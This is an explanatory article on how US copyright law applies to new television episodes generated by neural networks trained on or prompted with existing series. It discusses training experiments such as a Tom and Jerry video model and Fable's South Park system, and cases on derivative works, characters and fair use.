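# Copyright in New Episodes Made by a Neural Network Trained on a Television Series

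## What does copyright in a television series protect?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. To train one, developers run examples through it and adjust the weights until the program can reproduce the patterns in them. If the examples are episodes of a television series, the program can then generate new scenes with the same characters, sets, voices and look in response to a typed request (a prompt). Copyright law determines whether the company that owns the series has any legal control over those scenes. Most of the lawsuits so far have been in the United States, so it makes sense to begin with US law, nearly all of which is older than the technology.

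### An episode and its layers

The federal copyright statute, *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, protects "original works of authorship" from the moment someone fixes them in a lasting form, such as a typed script or a video file. Most of it dates from the Copyright Act of 1976. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Hollywood and the rest of the western states, publishes model jury instructions. Under its *17.1 Preliminary Instruction*, a work is original if the author created it independently and with a minimal degree of creativity. The House committee that reported the 1976 bill chose not to add any test of novelty or artistic merit, so a forgettable sitcom gets the same protection as a celebrated one.

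Each episode of a television series is a separate work with its own copyright. A show with eighty episodes therefore has at least eighty copyrights, and a claimant has to say which of them the defendant infringed. Midpage's *Moonbug Entertainment Limited v. Babybus* (2023) summarises a dispute that proceeded work by work. Moonbug, which owns the children's cartoon *CoComelon*, sued the Chinese company BabyBus over 42 *CoComelon* works. BabyBus conceded wilful infringement of seven, and the judge left the others to the jury.

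An episode also contains several kinds of work. The script is a literary or dramatic work, the theme song and score are musical works, and the character designs and storyboards of an animated show are pictorial works. The finished recording is a "motion picture", which the U.S. Code defines as a series of related images that give an impression of motion, together with any accompanying sounds. The soundtrack is part of the motion picture, not a separate "sound recording". These categories overlap by design, so a generated scene that contains no frame of the original footage may still take from the script, if its characters speak lines that the show's writers wrote.

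Different people can own the copyright in different parts of a series. For example, a producer may license an existing song for the opening titles while someone else owns it. For the other parts, studios commonly have writers and crew agree in writing that their contributions are "works made for hire", which makes the studio the legal author.

### The owner's exclusive rights

Section 106 of the U.S. Code gives the copyright owner six exclusive rights. Applied to a television series, they are the rights to:

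- reproduce an episode in copies;
- prepare derivative works based on it;
- distribute copies to the public, whether by sale, rental or lending;
- perform it publicly, which for an episode means showing its images in sequence or making its sounds audible;
- display it publicly, which covers single frames;
- perform sound recordings publicly by digital audio transmission, a right that matters for a soundtrack album and hardly at all for the episode itself.

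A defendant who violates any one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights has infringed. The House committee gave the example of a printer who copies a book but does not sell it and a retailer who sells the copies but did not print them; both are liable. The rights of performance and display cover only public showings, but "public" is broad enough to include a stream that subscribers watch separately, at home, at different times. The wording of the rights to reproduce and to prepare derivative works does not limit them to public acts.

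The statute defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works". Its examples include translations, dramatisations, film versions and abridgments, and the list ends with "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". The list omits sequels and further episodes, but Congress meant it as illustrative, and the final phrase is broad.

According to the committee's report, a new work must incorporate some portion of the old one to infringe, so a detailed commentary on a novel, or music inspired by it, would not normally qualify. The maker of a derivative work can, however, infringe without fixing it in a permanent copy; the committee mentioned ballets and improvised performances. On that reading, a service that generated an episode live on the viewer's screen could not rely on never having saved it as a defence.

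### Ideas and expression

How much of an old work counts as a "portion" depends on what its author owned. Under section 102(b), copyright never extends to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". In a 1985 case quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright*, the Supreme Court wrote, "No author may copyright his ideas or the facts he narrates." The preliminary jury instruction has the easiest version to use, in which the idea is the "what" of a work and the expression is the "how".

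Copyright in a television series protects its expression: the dialogue as written, the particular chain of events in a plot, the images, and characters with enough distinctive detail (how much is enough is a separate question). It does not protect premises, genres, formats or styles, which make up much of what people would mention when describing a show. Anyone may make a hospital drama, a comedy shot as a fake documentary, or a series about a chemistry teacher who starts manufacturing drugs to pay for his cancer treatment, and anyone may use flat colours and thick outlines. But a rival series may not copy *Breaking Bad*'s Walter White, with his history, his manner and his lines.

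Two further doctrines narrow what copyright protects. The first excludes stock scenes, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. These are incidents and settings that a genre all but requires, such as the interrogation room in a police drama. The second, merger, excludes expression when an idea can be expressed in only one or a very few ways, because protecting the expression would also protect the idea.

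Both came up in the *CoComelon* litigation, over the similarity between that show's cartoon baby, JJ, and BabyBus's cartoon baby, JoJo. BabyBus argued on appeal that the jury should have been instructed on merger, because there are only so many ways to show a cartoon baby in a happy family brushing their teeth. In a 2025 ruling reproduced by Hall Approved, the Ninth Circuit held that any error in omitting that instruction would have been harmless, and that even if some visual features come with the genre of animated babies, a wide range of creative choices remains. BabyBus was free to make a cartoon about a baby, but the jury had found JoJo "virtually identical" to JJ.

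This distinction is important in any dispute over a machine-made episode. A network can extract both general features of a series, such as its pacing, colour palette and kind of joke, and very specific ones, such as a face or a catchphrase. Its users will rarely know which kind a given scene contains.

### What a claimant must prove

Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement*, a claimant must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not. "Copying" here means violating any of the section 106 rights, so it includes unauthorised streaming.

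A studio can usually prove ownership easily, though it may own fewer rights than it appears to. Owners can sell the exclusive rights separately, so the Ninth Circuit's *17.6 Copyright Infringement* lets a claimant rely on the transfer of one specific right, such as the right to make derivative works. A broadcaster that bought only the right to air a series would have trouble suing over new episodes.

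The copying requirement has two parts. The defendant must have in fact copied the work, and must have taken enough protected expression for the copying to be unlawful. The Ninth Circuit separated these questions in *Skidmore v. Zeppelin* (2020), a case about the song "Stairway to Heaven".

A claimant can prove copying in fact with direct evidence, such as an admission, but the evidence is more often circumstantial. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, the claimant must then show either that the defendant had access to the work and the two works share substantial similarities, or that the works are so strikingly similar that coincidence cannot explain it. The Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement* defines access as a reasonable opportunity to see the work before the later one was created. Proving copying circumstantially creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut with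 evidence of independent creation. In a 1971 case over jewellery, the defendants had access to the claimant's pin and made pins that obviously resembled it, but they won because the trial court believed they had designed theirs independently.

With a neural network, training records can settle much of this. If a developer admits to training a single-series model (one trained further on a single show to generate more of it) on every episode, access is hard to dispute. With a general-purpose model, the claimant relies more on resemblance, because the developer trained it on a huge mixed collection and may not have published the contents. The access instruction covers access by either the defendant or "whoever created the work", but it leaves open who that is when a user who has never watched the show types a vague prompt and a familiar character appears.

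Copying too slight for an average audience to recognise does not infringe, even if the defendant admits it. The comment to the preliminary instruction cites *Newton v. Diamond* (2004) for this rule. For more than trivial copying, the test is substantial similarity, meaning whether the later work has taken enough protected expression from the earlier one to infringe it. Judges set aside unprotected elements before comparing the works, so they must first separate ideas from expression. The Ninth Circuit's version of the test has two parts, one analytical and one based on an ordinary audience's impression.

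The defendant must also have caused the infringement. A party infringes directly when it makes, shows or distributes the copy itself. For websites, the Ninth Circuit looks for some control beyond the general running of the site, such as selecting the material or instigating the copying. A platform that only lets users upload and share files does not meet that standard, but it may still face secondary liability, which is responsibility for infringement that someone else carries out. An AI video service does not fit neatly into either category, because the customer writes the prompt but the service's own system generates the video.

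### Fair use

A claimant who proves all of this can still lose to fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Congress wrote it into the 1976 Act as section 107, after more than a century of judge-made law, and told courts to weigh four factors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index*, a database of court decisions from the agency that registers copyrights, explains each of them:

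1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Courts look more kindly on noncommercial and educational uses, and on transformative ones, meaning uses that serve a further purpose or have a different character from the original and do not take its place.
2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Fiction gets more shelter than fact, which puts a scripted series near the protected end.
3. **The amount and substantiality of the portion used.** Taking a lot weighs against the user, and so does taking a little if it is the "heart" of the work, although some courts have found the use of an entire work fair.
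4. **The effect on the market.** Courts ask whether the use displaces sales or other income, and what would happen to the work's value if everybody did the same.

No fixed number of seconds or percentage of an episode is safe. Judges weigh the factors together, case by case, and may add others.

### Three points at which a neural network could infringe

Making an episode with a neural network involves several acts, possibly by different people, and each act needs its own analysis. The fullest official treatment is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, whose part on training came out in May 2025 as a "pre-publication version". It still had that status in July 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026). The report may persuade judges but does not bind them. Its division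 of the problem is useful even to readers who disagree with its conclusions on fair use.

A developer can first infringe copyright when copying the episodes for training. The developer has to download them or rip them from discs, convert them to a suitable format, and move them to fast storage. The Copyright Office considers that these steps "clearly implicate" the right of reproduction, and most commenters agreed or did not dispute this. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. So the developer needs permission or a defence, and the defence is nearly always fair use.

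The weights are more contentious. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described weights as numbers that reflect statistical relationships. The Office said that whether the weights contain a copy depends on the model. If a model can produce a near-exact copy of a training example that was not in the prompt, the example must be in the weights in some form, much as a photograph is in a JPEG file, which also consists of numbers. This is called memorisation. Anyone who copies weights containing a memorised episode may be copying the episode, even if they had no part in the training. The Office sees no infringement in copying weights that hold no substantial protected expression.

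The generated scenes may themselves infringe. Users have obtained near-exact film stills and recognisable copyrighted characters from image generators. The Office considers that such outputs likely infringe the reproduction right and, where they adapt the original, the derivative work right.

Courts judge each of these separately, and the results can differ. A rival studio might buy a licence to train on a series and still infringe by releasing an episode that the licence did not cover. Another developer might be liable for training on pirated copies even though its model produces a police drama that resembles the original only in genre.

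## How does a neural network trained on a series make new episodes?

Most current video generators are diffusion models. To train one, a developer takes short clips with written descriptions, adds random noise to the clips, and adjusts the network's weights until it can estimate the noise accurately. The network can then generate a clip from a description alone, starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time until a clip that fits the description remains. It does not use the training clips at this stage, so anything it reproduces from a show must come from its weights or the prompt.

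An episode is harder to make than a clip because it also needs a story, dialogue, voices, and shots that fit together. People have tried to make episodes by training a model on the one series, by prompting a general-purpose model whose training data included the series, and by connecting several models in sequence. The copying happens at a different point in each method, and often a different person does it.

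### Training on one series

The earliest example here involved only still images. For *A Study of Cross-domain Generative Models Applied to Cartoon Series*, Hassan and Crandall (2017) captured a frame about every three seconds from four seasons each of *The Simpsons* and *Family Guy*, or some 30,000 images per show. They used an older design, the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The generated images were 64 by 64 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, and had the yellow skin and general look of *The Simpsons*. When the researchers doubled the resolution, however, the network produced nearly the same picture over and over.

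Hassan and Crandall also checked whether the new frames were just copies by looking up the closest training frames for each one. One generated picture resembled the *Family Guy* parents talking in their bedroom, while the closest real frames showed them talking in the kitchen. At the end of the paper they suggested that training on whole series might lead to "generating new episodes that fit the stylistic mores of a given series".

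Those networks began with random weights and trained only on cartoons. A single show is too small a sample to teach a network how water pours or how a door closes, so developers now usually fine-tune, which means taking a model already trained on a huge general collection and continuing its training on the show. Before this training can start, they have to copy the episodes to disk, cut them into short clips and attach a description to each clip. Afterwards they could delete every episode and the model would still work. The finished model is the original with its weights shifted towards the show, so making it involved copying first the general collection and then the episodes, probably by two different parties.

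Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a network by training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. A network stores its weights in large grids of numbers. A grid W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA uses W + BA in place of W, where B is a grid of 4,096 by, say, 16 and A is a grid of 16 by 4,096. Training adjusts only B and A, which together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Someone who uploads a LoRA for a cartoon shares only a small file, which contains the change made by training on the cartoon and does nothing without the base model.

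Enthusiasts often combine LoRA with DreamBooth, a method that ties a new subject to a word the model does not otherwise use, so that including the word in a prompt produces the character. *Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) adapts this combination to generate any number of new characters in the style of a few drawn by people. A fan could use the same kind of tool to generate Bart Simpson or a new resident of Springfield.

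### The *Tom and Jerry* experiment

The most fully documented model trained on a single series comes from researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and three other American universities. In *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) wanted to generate a minute of video with a plot, and chose *Tom and Jerry* as the test. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer made these cartoons for cinemas, and they reached television only later, but this makes little difference to copyright because a short has its own copyright just as an episode does. Warner Bros. now owns the cartoons through its subsidiary Turner Entertainment, and the paper mentions no licence.

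The researchers report using 81 episodes released between 1940 and 1948, each about five minutes long, or roughly seven hours in all. They first ran the old footage through a program that sharpens video. Human annotators then divided each cartoon into scenes and each scene into three-second segments. They wrote a paragraph for every segment, averaging 98 words, on the background, characters, action and camera movement, because the model can only link words to pictures if the descriptions are good. This process matters for copyright because the researchers made several generations of copies before any training began: the collected files, the sharpened versions and the segments.

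The researchers started from CogVideo-X, a video model with five billion weights that could produce only three seconds at a time. Longer clips are hard to generate because the model uses self-attention, which compares every piece of the video with every other piece. One minute of video contains more than 300,000 pieces, and the computation needed to compare them grows with the square of their number. Generating a minute this way would have taken 11 times as long as generating twenty separate three-second clips.

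The researchers kept self-attention within each three-second segment and added new layers to carry information across the whole minute. Each new layer contains a small neural network that keeps training while the video is being generated, which explains the "test-time training" in the paper's title. As this network passes over the sequence, it adjusts to what it has processed so far, so it works as a memory of, for instance, what the kitchen looked like from the other side. The memory is different for every video and separate from the lasting weights learned from the cartoons.

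The researchers fine-tuned CogVideo-X in five stages, on clips of 3, 9, 18, 30 and 63 seconds. They adjusted the entire model in the first stage but only some of its layers in the other four, to avoid losing too much of what it had learned in its earlier training. The whole run took the equivalent of 50 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, or 12,800 chip-hours, which is beyond the means of a hobbyist but within those of a small company.

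To get a new cartoon, a user writes a plot of five to eight sentences. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, expands it into about twenty sentences and then into a storyboard with a paragraph for every three seconds. The video model turns the storyboard into a minute of animation in one pass, with no editing afterwards. In one of the published examples, Tom carries a briefcase to an office in the World Trade Center, where Jerry chews through his computer cable. The video model learned to draw Tom from the cartoons, but no cartoon from the 1940s contains a desktop computer, so it must have learned to draw one during CogVideo-X's earlier training.

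Dalal and colleagues write that "every story is newly created". That may well be true of the plots, but it can't be true of Tom and Jerry, because the researchers trained the model to reproduce how the characters look and move. Unlike Hassan and Crandall, Dalal and colleagues don't report searching for generated frames that closely match the training footage, so their paper doesn't show how much of the drawing is new.

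The researchers used Claude to write 100 plots, then generated one video per plot with each of four methods: their own and three that handle long sequences with less computation. People recruited online saw two videos of the same plot, without knowing which method had made them, and picked the better one on a single criterion, such as natural motion or consistency between scenes. The new method led the runner-up by 34 points on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a 34-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, a modest advantage. The lead came from smoother motion, better appearance and more consistent scenes, while the two methods were about level at following the text.

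The raters compared the methods only with one another, not with a real *Tom and Jerry* cartoon, so the scores don't measure whether anyone would mistake the output for a real one. The researchers point out boxes that change shape from one segment to the next, cheese that hangs in the air, and a kitchen that suddenly brightens when Tom turns round. They blame these faults partly on the size of the base model, which was small even then.

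### Prompting a general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose model trains it once on the whole collection, without selecting a particular series, perhaps years before anyone types that series' name. The collection may contain the episodes themselves, as well as trailers, stills, fan art and plot summaries, so the developer could have copied much of a show without copying any episode in full. The finished model has one set of weights, adjusted on all of this material. No part of it is set aside for the series, and the developer may be unable to say how much of the series it contains.

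A model can still imitate a famous show closely. In 2025, users of OpenAI's video app Sora 2 generated many recognisable characters. An early example with text comes from Fable Studio, a San Francisco Bay Area company that generated episodes of *South Park* in 2023. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Maas, Carey and colleagues wrote that they didn't need to fine-tune a language model on the show, because OpenAI's GPT-4 could already imitate its humour and its characters' personalities and way of talking. They stated as fact that this was because GPT-4's training data contained transcripts of most *South Park* episodes, though they worked at Fable, not OpenAI. The imitation is decent evidence that the training data included a lot of *South Park* text, but it doesn't show whether that text was full transcripts or the many pages of quotations and episode summaries that fans have put online.

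A user can also put material from a show directly into the prompt. Many video generators now accept reference images, such as a still from an episode, along with text, and are designed to keep the person or setting in those images consistent. The user then does the copying at the moment of generation, whether or not the developer trained on the series.

### Assembling a system: SHOW-1

Animation is already divided into separate jobs, and there are models for most of them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025) review the stages of production in *Generative AI for Cel-Animation*. Language models write scripts, image generators design characters and sets, and specialised video models draw the frames between key poses or add colour to line drawings. Other programs produce music and sound effects or match mouth movements to speech. Editing the finished shots together was the only stage for which they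 found no dedicated tool.

Fable's system, SHOW-1, was an assembly of this kind, and some of its parts contained far more *South Park* material than others. For the pictures, Maas and colleagues collected about 1,200 characters and 600 background images from the show. They used DreamBooth to train two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on this collection. One version drew single characters against a plain colour, so that software could cut them out and animate them, and the other drew empty locations. They also cloned each character's voice in advance. These parts are single-series models in the full sense, because their developers chose the show, copied from it and trained on the copies.

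GPT-4 wrote the script without further training. An operator typed in an idea for the episode, usually a synopsis with the main events for each of 14 scenes. The system then sent GPT-4 a chain of prompts, first for a scene's title and then for its dialogue, and used summaries of earlier scenes to keep the story on course. Each scene took up to a minute to generate. Other software placed the characters, chose the camera angles and played the cloned voices. The result ran 22 minutes, the length of a normal episode. To supply story material, Fable also ran a simulated town whose inhabitants had needs, moods and daily routines. For *South Park*, the prompts took only the time of day and the name of the location from the simulation, because GPT-4 had already learned so much about the show.

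In a system like this, what was learned from the series is spread across several models. The character designs are in the two image models and the voices are in the clones. Whatever GPT-4 could reproduce of the scripts was on OpenAI's servers. If the owners of *South Park* had sued over an episode, they would have had to trace the drawings and voices to Fable's own copying, and the jokes to OpenAI's training of GPT-4, which Fable neither carried out nor controlled.

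Some people doubted the demonstration when it appeared in July 2023. The Decoder's *AI-generated South Park episode may be a hoax* listed several reasons. The project's address was on Baudrillard Drive, a street that does not exist, and its team page showed AI-generated portraits. The chief executive's name, Julian B. Adler, was close to an anagram of Jean Baudrillard, the French philosopher known for writing about simulations. These clues look like an elaborate joke, and they concern the website more than the software. Fable had existed since 2018. Axios' *AI grabs "South Park" director's chair* (2023) offers better evidence, since its journalists supplied their own idea, an AI that tries to take the show away from its creators, Trey Parker and Matt Stone, and got an episode back. But Fable ran that demonstration for the press, and it can't show how many attempts the company discarded or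 how much its staff tidied up.

No one has reported that Fable had permission from the show's owners. Fable's chief executive, Edward Saatchi, said that the company was not in talks with *South Park*'s creators and was not releasing SHOW-1 commercially, according to ETCentric's *Fable's AI Showrunner App Generates Complete TV Episodes*. The paper by Maas and colleagues contains no disclaimer about rights. It describes how users might push an existing show in directions its owners never conceived, for example by making the hot-headed Cartman slowly turn shy and naive.

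Fable became known for unlicensed *South Park* episodes, but it launched its commercial product, Showrunner, with a series of its own, *Exit Valley*. ETCentric's *Amazon Invests in Fable, Creator of the 'Showrunner' AI App* describes the series as a satire set in "Sim Francisco". Users could type a few words to create a scene or an entire episode, either from scratch or in a story world that someone else had made on the platform. TheWrap's *Amazon Invests in Fable, Company Behind 'Netflix of AI' Streaming Platform* reported that Amazon bought a stake of undisclosed size in 2025. For established characters, Fable sought licenses. *Showrunner* (2025), an article from the University of Southern California, reported that the company was negotiating with Disney that September over a deal that would leave Disney in full ownership.

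### Long video in late 2026

The length of a single generated clip has barely changed since the *Tom and Jerry* experiment. In March 2025, the longest publicly available clip was 20 seconds, from OpenAI's Sora, according to Dalal and colleagues. On 5 November 2026, Google announced a model that generates 15 seconds at a time (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Its clips are 50% longer than its predecessor's and follow reference images more closely, according to Oberoi (*Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026).

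The progress has come in joining clips together. When a model generates each shot separately, the heroine's coat may change colour between shots, or a new window may appear in her kitchen. *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first uses software to list every character, object and location in the script, including the state each should be in at each shot. A second model labels frames from the finished shots. Before each new shot, the system picks the most useful of those frames and includes them in the prompt. It uses the video generator as its developer released it.

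Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ViMax*, divide the work among several cooperating AI agents, which plan the story, track how characters and places change, and check the footage for mistakes. Google researchers wrote in *Automating coherent long-form video generation* (Google Research, September 2026) that their similar system overcomes "identity drift", in which a character gradually turns into somebody else.

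*A²RD* (2026), one of the papers linked from Google's announcement, describes a system that keeps a memory of the footage so far, generates the next segment, and revises faulty frames before the error can spread. On ten videos of ten minutes each, the system scored 90.5% for consistency of characters, 91.5% for objects and 84% for settings. The sample was small and an AI model did the scoring, but each video was ten times as long as the *Tom and Jerry* cartoons.

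None of these systems needs training on the show it is continuing. If a user gives one pictures of an existing cast to start from, and the video service allows it, the software will try to keep those faces consistent, as it would with original characters. One task in *VAHBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make long videos, requires three one-minute episodes of an office drama about stolen work. The characters' faces, clothes, accessories and relative heights must stay the same throughout, the first two episodes must each end on a cliffhanger, and each episode must have fewer than 125 spoken words.

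People outside research labs are already using AI to make programmes of full television length. C21Media's *AI-produced British sitcom No Big Deal launches on YouTube* reported in September 2026 on an original comedy that a person wrote and AI tools otherwise produced. A few weeks later Matt Brittin, the director-general of the BBC, told a television convention that somebody had sent him a 50-minute AI-generated episode of *Doctor Who* and that it was "pretty good". In *Russell T Davies responds after BBC director-general claims AI Doctor Who episode*, Hibbs (2026) reports both Brittin's remark and the response from Davies, who used to run the programme. Davies thought that fans were now making episodes of almost broadcast quality, and that "we're essentially looking at the end of copyright". Brittin had spent 18 years at Google before joining the BBC, and one man's opinion of one video is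 weak evidence of quality. The episode does show that someone could make 50 minutes of a BBC series without the BBC's involvement.

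## When is a new episode a derivative work, whoever makes it?

In an American court, the BBC could argue that the 50-minute AI-made episode of *Doctor Who* is an unlicensed derivative work, just as it could if actors and a camera crew had made it. Judges developed the rule in disputes over things that people made, including a film treatment, a quiz book and a replica car, and no court has exempted machines from it.

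### Taking more than inspiration

In everyday speech, a film can be "based on" a play that gave its writer only an idea. Lisa Litchfield relied on a meaning almost that loose in the Ninth Circuit's *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984). She had written *Lokey from Maldemar*, a one-act musical about two aliens stranded on Earth who befriend two children. Universal rejected it as a film project in 1979. Steven Spielberg's *E.T.* opened three years later. In both stories, an alien learns English, moves objects by thought, heals someone and says goodbye to its human friends before going home.

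The defendants won without a trial, even though they conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that they had access to the play. The judges found that the plots were similar only at a general level, which copyright does not protect, and that the two works felt completely different. *E.T.* focuses on the bond between a boy and an alien, while the play uses caricatures to show mankind divided by fear and hate.

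Litchfield also argued that the right to prepare derivative works covered any work based on hers, so she did not need to prove substantial similarity. The Ninth Circuit called this "frivolous". It relied on the House committee's statement that an infringing work must incorporate some portion of the copyrighted work. It also relied on its own earlier definition, under which a work is derivative only if it would infringe had its maker used the material without consent. On its own, that definition is circular, because making an unlicensed derivative work is one way to infringe. In practice, it means that courts apply the substantial similarity test to derivative works too.

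A claimant who proves that a new episode is an unlicensed derivative work has therefore usually proved unlawful reproduction as well. *The Right to Prepare Derivative Work* says courts have traditionally treated unlicensed films of plays and novels as infringing copies, but could equally have called them infringing derivative works, because the claimant has to prove the same things. Occasionally a work infringes only one of the two rights, as in the House committee's example of an improvised performance. In 2008 a federal judge in New York found that an unlicensed encyclopaedia of the *Harry Potter* books had copied too much from them but was not a derivative work, because it used the material for reference and did not retell the stories. A new episode tells a story with its borrowed material, so it is unlikely to avoid being a derivative work for that reason.

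A more recent case involved an actual sequel. In 1983 Ehud Yonay published "Top Guns", a magazine article about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots. Paramount bought the rights and released *Top Gun* in 1986, with a credit saying that the article had "suggested" it. Yonay's heirs took the rights back in 2020, as the statute allows, and sued when Paramount released *Top Gun: Maverick* two years later. The new film built on the 1986 one, bringing back the hero and his rival and adding the son of the hero's dead friend. But in *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corporation* (2026), the Ninth Circuit required the heirs to identify something in the sequel that came from the article, and they could not.

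None of the pilots in the article appears in the film. The only dialogue the two share is "fight's on", which real pilots say before exercises. Both mention that the F-14's wings sweep back, which is a fact about the plane, but the film doesn't use Yonay's comparison of the open wings to an eagle's. In July 2026 the heirs asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Under the current ruling, a sequel can be a derivative work of the film before it without being a derivative work of everything that inspired that film.

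### When a character has protection of its own

Litchfield might have had a stronger claim if Lokey himself had appeared in Spielberg's film. The Copyright Act does not list characters among the kinds of work it protects, but courts have long protected some of them separately from the stories they appear in. The leading modern test comes from the Ninth Circuit's *DC Comics v. Mark Towle* (2015), which concerned the Batmobile.

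Mark Towle sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile, as seen in the 1966 *Batman* television series and the 1989 film, for about $90,000 each. DC Comics, which publishes the comic books, sued him. Towle replied that the Batmobile was not something copyright could protect. The court drew a three-part test from its earlier decisions. A character in a comic book, television programme or film has its own protection if it:

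- has physical as well as conceptual qualities;
- is "sufficiently delineated" to be recognisable as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent traits, though it may change its looks;
- is "especially distinctive" and contains some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile passed the test because it has had a physical form since 1941, it nearly always looks like a bat, and it is always a fast crime-fighting car with weapons ahead of their time. Towle pointed out that one comic from 1988 drew it as a tank. The judges compared this to a costume change, like James Bond switching from swimming trunks to a dinner jacket.

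A well-drawn cartoon character qualifies for copyright protection more easily than most characters. An artist has to choose the shape of its head, the colour of its clothes and the way it stands, and animators repeat those choices in every episode, whereas a novelist can leave them to the reader. In a 1978 case about underground comics that showed Disney's characters taking drugs and having casual sex, the Ninth Circuit protected the characters because a comic book character is more likely than a purely literary one to contain some unique expression. Since a 1954 case about the detective Sam Spade, the court had applied a much harsher test to characters who exist only in words, asking whether the character "constituted the story being told".

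Live-action characters can qualify too, through their traits. Several actors have played Bond, but he keeps his marksmanship, his sophistication and his taste in martinis. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect a masked magician because he wore ordinary magician's clothes and did nothing except perform tricks and reveal how they worked. Most long-running series have plenty of similarly generic characters, like the gruff police captain or the nosy neighbour, and another show may have its own. A cartoon shopkeeper with one line may also be too slight to qualify as a character, but that does not make the drawings of him free to copy.

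Towle also argued that DC did not own the two versions he had copied, because other companies had made the series and the film under licence. The court held that the owner of an original work keeps its rights in whatever an adaptation takes from it. In a 1990 case over a film of a Cornell Woolrich story, the U.S. Supreme Court had already rejected the idea that making a new work extinguishes the rights in the old one. Copying an adaptation therefore indirectly copies the original too. Someone who trained a model only on a licensed remake could still be copying the characters of the first series, and might face claims from the owners of both works.

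### An unsolicited *Rocky IV*

The case closest to a fan's new episode is *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), decided by the federal trial court in Los Angeles. Timothy Anderson saw *Rocky III* in June 1982 and wrote a 31-page treatment (a prose outline) for a fourth film. He hoped that Sylvester Stallone, who wrote the films and played Rocky, would use it, and he credited Stallone as co-author. In October he discussed it with the president of MGM, the studio, who by Anderson's account promised "big bucks" if MGM used it.

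Most of Anderson's plot was new. An East German boxer, Adolph Heinemann, takes the world title from Clubber Lang, Rocky's opponent in the third film. Rocky, now a promoter, goes broke and returns to his old apartment and a job in a meat-packing plant. He makes a comeback, trains in a Paris bordello and a London nunnery, and beats Heinemann beside the Berlin Wall. Stallone's *Rocky IV*, released in 1985, also had Rocky fight a boxer from the Eastern bloc, and Anderson sued.

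Anderson lost, and the judge found that he was the infringer. The judge wrote that Rocky, his wife Adrian, her brother Paulie, Apollo Creed and Lang were among the most fully developed characters in American film. They passed even the harsh test from the Sam Spade case, since the films were about these people more than about any intricate plot. Anderson had kept their names and relationships and built on their past. The judge saw no need for the usual detailed comparison, because Anderson had used Stallone's characters rather than creating similar ones. The treatment infringed even though its plot was new and nobody had filmed or published it. Anderson also could not claim copyright in any part of the treatment, though that is a separate question of ownership.

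The judge noted that anyone may use a symbolic fight between an American and a Russian, or training scenes, which any boxing film will have. If Anderson had written the same plot about a boxer he had invented, with a different history and different friends, he probably would not have infringed copyright.

The trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and he decided only that the characters were protected as a group when someone moves them wholesale into a sequel. He did not decide whether any of them except Rocky would qualify alone, or what would happen if a writer took less. The Ninth Circuit later addressed part of this in the Batmobile case, where it protected a single character. It too skipped the usual comparison, because the defendant, Towle, admitted copying the designs.

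### Books about television series

Anderson wrote a new story, but a person can also make a derivative work without adding to the story. In October 1990, a few months after *Twin Peaks* began on ABC, Publications International brought out a 128-page guide to it. The book had chapters on the actors, the music and the show's creators, and one that retold the first eight episodes in detail. The cover had a disclaimer that the publisher had no connection with the show.

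In *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd* (1993), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that a guide to the television series infringed copyright in its scripts. The publisher objected that it had never seen the scripts, but the judges treated watching the broadcasts as equivalent because they contained nearly all of the scripts' protected expression. The guide shared 89 lines of dialogue with the scripts, about 11 per episode, which was enough for substantial similarity. Its chapter of plots also followed every twist in order. The court held that the guide was a derivative work because it had moved a substantial amount of the scripts from one medium to another. The judges also rejected a fair use defence. They accepted that a guide may comment on a show, but found that the summaries went into far more detail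 than commentary required and might have hurt the market for authorised books.

Taking only scattered details from a series may not avoid this result. Beth Golub's *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test* contained 643 trivia questions drawn from 84 of the 86 *Seinfeld* episodes broadcast by then. Only 41 of the questions or answers used the show's dialogue, and the two sides estimated that she had quoted between 3.6% and 5.6% of the episode she used most. NBC, which broadcast the show, asked for free copies to give away, and the executive producer called it "a fun little book". The production company still sued and won $403,000, and the Second Circuit upheld the judgment in *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.* (1998).

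The defence had a serious argument that the court should consider how much Golub took from each episode separately, because each has its own copyright and the statute refers to "the copyrighted work" in the singular. The judges instead chose to treat a continuous series as a single work for this purpose and add up the fragments. This matters a good deal for a generated episode, which might take a joke from one old episode, a gesture from another and a bit of family history from a third, each perhaps too little to infringe alone. The ruling binds only federal courts in the Second Circuit's three states, so a judge in California could assess each episode separately.

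Golub also argued that she had copied facts, such as that Kramer enjoys going to the airport because the baggage carousels hypnotise him. But a writer made that up, and the court held that invented facts are expression. It did not matter that nobody could reconstruct an episode from the quiz. A character's backstory can therefore count towards infringement when a new episode uses it, even if fans treat it as common knowledge.

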